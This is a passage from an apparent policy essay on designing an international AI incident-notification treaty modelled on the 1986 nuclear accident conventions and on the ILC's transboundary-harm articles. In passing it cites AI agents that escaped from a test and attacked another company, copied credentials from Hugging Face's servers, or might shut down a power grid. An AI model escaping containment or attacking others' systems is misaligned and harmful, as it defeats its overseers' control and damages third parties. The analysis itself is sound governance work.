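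An AI treaty could cover accidents but exclude operations that a government ordered. It would include accidents with a model that a defence ministry was testing. The American position on reactors in 1986 is a partial precedent. Reporting such an accident would still reveal something about the ministry's systems, and a victim could not easily tell an accident from an attack that someone later described as an accident. At first, governments would probably accept no more than voluntary reports of military accidents, with public promises like those of 1986.

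Private ownership did not stop the nuclear treaties, since American utilities were private companies in 1986. Frontier AI differs in that most countries have no regulator who can demand the facts from the companies. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that AI's most important divide may be between public and private power. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in a Stanford University index. Chesterman adds that international organisations are often ill-suited to private participation, and often oppose it. An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch raises the opposite concern, that companies already attend meetings once reserved for states and may set the terms there. A treaty between governments can meet both concerns if each government passes the duty on to companies by law, as the EU has begun to do.

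AI companies also have less reason to want a treaty than reactor makers had in 1957, because they grew to their present size without special protection from lawsuits. That may be changing as insurers withdraw. A government could offer exclusive liability rules or a public layer of cover in return for incident reports and outside reviews. Compensation rules for AI would then come after the reporting and review duties, or at the same time. In the nuclear case the compensation rules came first, and the industry did not accept such duties until after Chernobyl.

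The United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear conventions in 1986 as enemies, so rivalry alone cannot explain a refusal to sign one for AI. But neither expected a report on a reactor accident to help the other win the Cold War. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which Beijing denied. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a safety slowdown but also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. China objects to safety measures that could keep it from catching up.

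The failed Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, suggests which agreements such rivals will refuse. It would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A limit on training runs invites the same suspicion because it favours whoever is ahead, whereas a duty to warn leaves everyone's position unchanged. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told Lim and Kok that the alert channel requires shared vulnerabilities but not strategic trust. It is unclear whether anyone would use the channel. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

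The lack of an international AI agency is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Chesterman sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate existing work, and a new scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI have followed. But the IAEA needs only a small permanent staff to relay warnings. Governments could also add AI incidents to the directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents that the United Nations opened in 2024. Reviews of developers and regulators would need a larger body with technical staff, which could come later.

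### Proposals for an AI treaty

According to the IAEA, Belgium's delegate suggested in September 1986 that the two new conventions could serve as a model for other sectors that threaten the environment. Several recent AI proposals borrow from the nuclear treaties, though mostly from the IAEA and its inspections.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid form of framework convention, with a wide scope and binding duties from the start on matters where states already agree. Under an ordinary framework convention, states first sign a general treaty with loosely defined duties and institutions, then add protocols with precise ones. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting the harmful chemicals two years later. Villalobos and Maas prefer the hybrid because, they warn, many framework conventions have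 proved ineffective. They also criticise proposals for new AI institutions that rely on light analogies and skip questions of treaty design.

Notification is a good candidate for those early binding duties, since the United States and China have both said they want a channel for AI incidents. A first protocol with contact points, log-based triggers and two-stage reports would be about as ambitious as what 62 states negotiated on nuclear accidents in four weeks.

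The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and many universities. The paper presents the IAEA as a model of both enforcement and cooperation, citing the notification, assistance and safety conventions. These conventions do not support the claim about enforcement, because the agency's compulsory inspections serve the Non-Proliferation Treaty and none of the three conventions provides for them. Anyone who wants enforceable AI safety rules needs a different precedent, and should expect the resistance that defeated Austria's proposal in 1986 and the Swiss amendment in 2015.

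A third design builds on China's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes giving it binding safety standards, incident reporting and a fund for technology transfer, while leaving military AI to separate treaties. Because the IAEA's statute took years to conclude and its members often deadlock, the article also recommends a framework convention with later protocols. It borrows a rule from civil aviation that a state departing from an international standard must notify the aviation agency of the difference. Equal votes would appeal to the many countries with no frontier developer. But the United States is unlikely to send its incident reports to an organisation that China founded, so a relay for warnings would work better inside an existing body.

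Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' own warnings about AI show an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate it.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Critics think comparing AI to nuclear energy is misleading. Chesterman, who made the case for an international AI agency in 2021, points out that nuclear energy uses a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials, whereas AI is loosely defined and its uses are hard to contain. The law professor Thomas Streinz told a 2023 panel that nobody can regulate AI like a nuclear power plant (Krivuts 2024, *Global AI Regulation*). Critics in Hatz's review also point to the speed of AI development, the difficulty of monitoring software and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement.

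Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful because it supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, gives examples of what failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI can also be instructive. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but her selection of sources favours it. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations, which probably excluded some of the analogy's sharpest critics.

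Most criticism of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology concerns bombs, uranium and inspectors. The accident conventions depend on a narrower similarity. In both fields, a few operators run something hazardous whose failure can hurt people in other countries. AI's speed and lack of a physical trace still weaken the comparison, and are reasons to change the conventions' triggers and review cycle. AI's breadth matters less, because a treaty can be limited to the frontier developers. Hatz's review also suggests that researchers have done little work on this part of nuclear law. It classes work on liability and incident reporting as domestic regulation, and the work on international agreements deals mainly with IAEA safeguards, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control.

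### What binds states without a new treaty

Villalobos and Maas note that some scholars would rather apply existing international law, and cite work by Coco and Dias on states' duties of care when they use AI. The most detailed general statement of such duties is the nineteen articles on preventing transboundary harm adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the United Nations General Assembly to codify international law. Governments have never made the articles a treaty, so they bind states only where they match customary international law. The International Court of Justice has confirmed part of them. In 2010 it held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. In 2015 it held that if the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour.

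The articles cover lawful activities that carry "a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". This definition suits frontier AI well in two respects. The states need not share a border, and the Commission counts as a risk both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, so a state cannot dismiss an AI catastrophe merely because it is unlikely. Under the Commission's commentary, "significant" harm must be measurable by objective standards and more than detectable, but it need not be serious.

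The word "physical" excludes much of the rest. The Commission chose it to keep out harm caused by a country's economic or monetary policies. If an agent shut down a foreign power grid, the harm would probably qualify, because people would lose heating and hospital equipment would stop. Copying credentials from Hugging Face's servers probably would not. Deleted business records are a borderline case, and propaganda and fake images are not covered. The articles therefore apply to the accidents that governments fear most, but to almost none of the incidents they have had to deal with so far.

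Where the articles apply, the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or reduce the risk. This is a duty of effort, so a state that takes those measures has not broken it even if an accident follows. Under the commentary, governments must take more care with more dangerous activities and are expected to keep up with technical developments. Before July 2026, American officials could have argued that nobody expected agents to escape from a test and attack another company, but they cannot argue that about the next case. The articles also call for prior authorisation of hazardous activities, while American federal law requires no permit to train or test a frontier model. A claimant could use that as evidence of insufficient care, but the United States would answer that the authorisation rule is not custom and that voluntary testing was appropriate.

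Open weights and foreign servers make it harder to say which state owes the duty. The articles place it on the state where the activity takes place or that otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. If an American company runs its agents in an Irish data centre, both countries could owe the duty. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer's government has no control over the copies, so that government's duty would have to concern the decision to allow publication.

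For deliberate misuse, the closest rule comes from cybersecurity. In 2015 a United Nations expert group agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard the duty of care behind it as binding law, while the United Kingdom and the United States have said that state practice does not yet establish such a rule for cyberspace. Even if the duty is binding, a government has to act only if it knows about the misuse or, on some readings, has reason to know.

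In 2006 the Commission added principles on compensation, which are also not binding. Like the nuclear treaties, they provide for insurance and for operator liability without proof of fault. Article 17 of the 2001 text may be more immediately useful. It requires a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay" and to pass on the relevant information it has. A government that suspects a foreign company's AI agent in its hospitals could cite the article when asking for the facts, as Shultz relied on customary law in 1986. If the other government refused, no international court could hear a claim without its consent, as was the case after Chernobyl.
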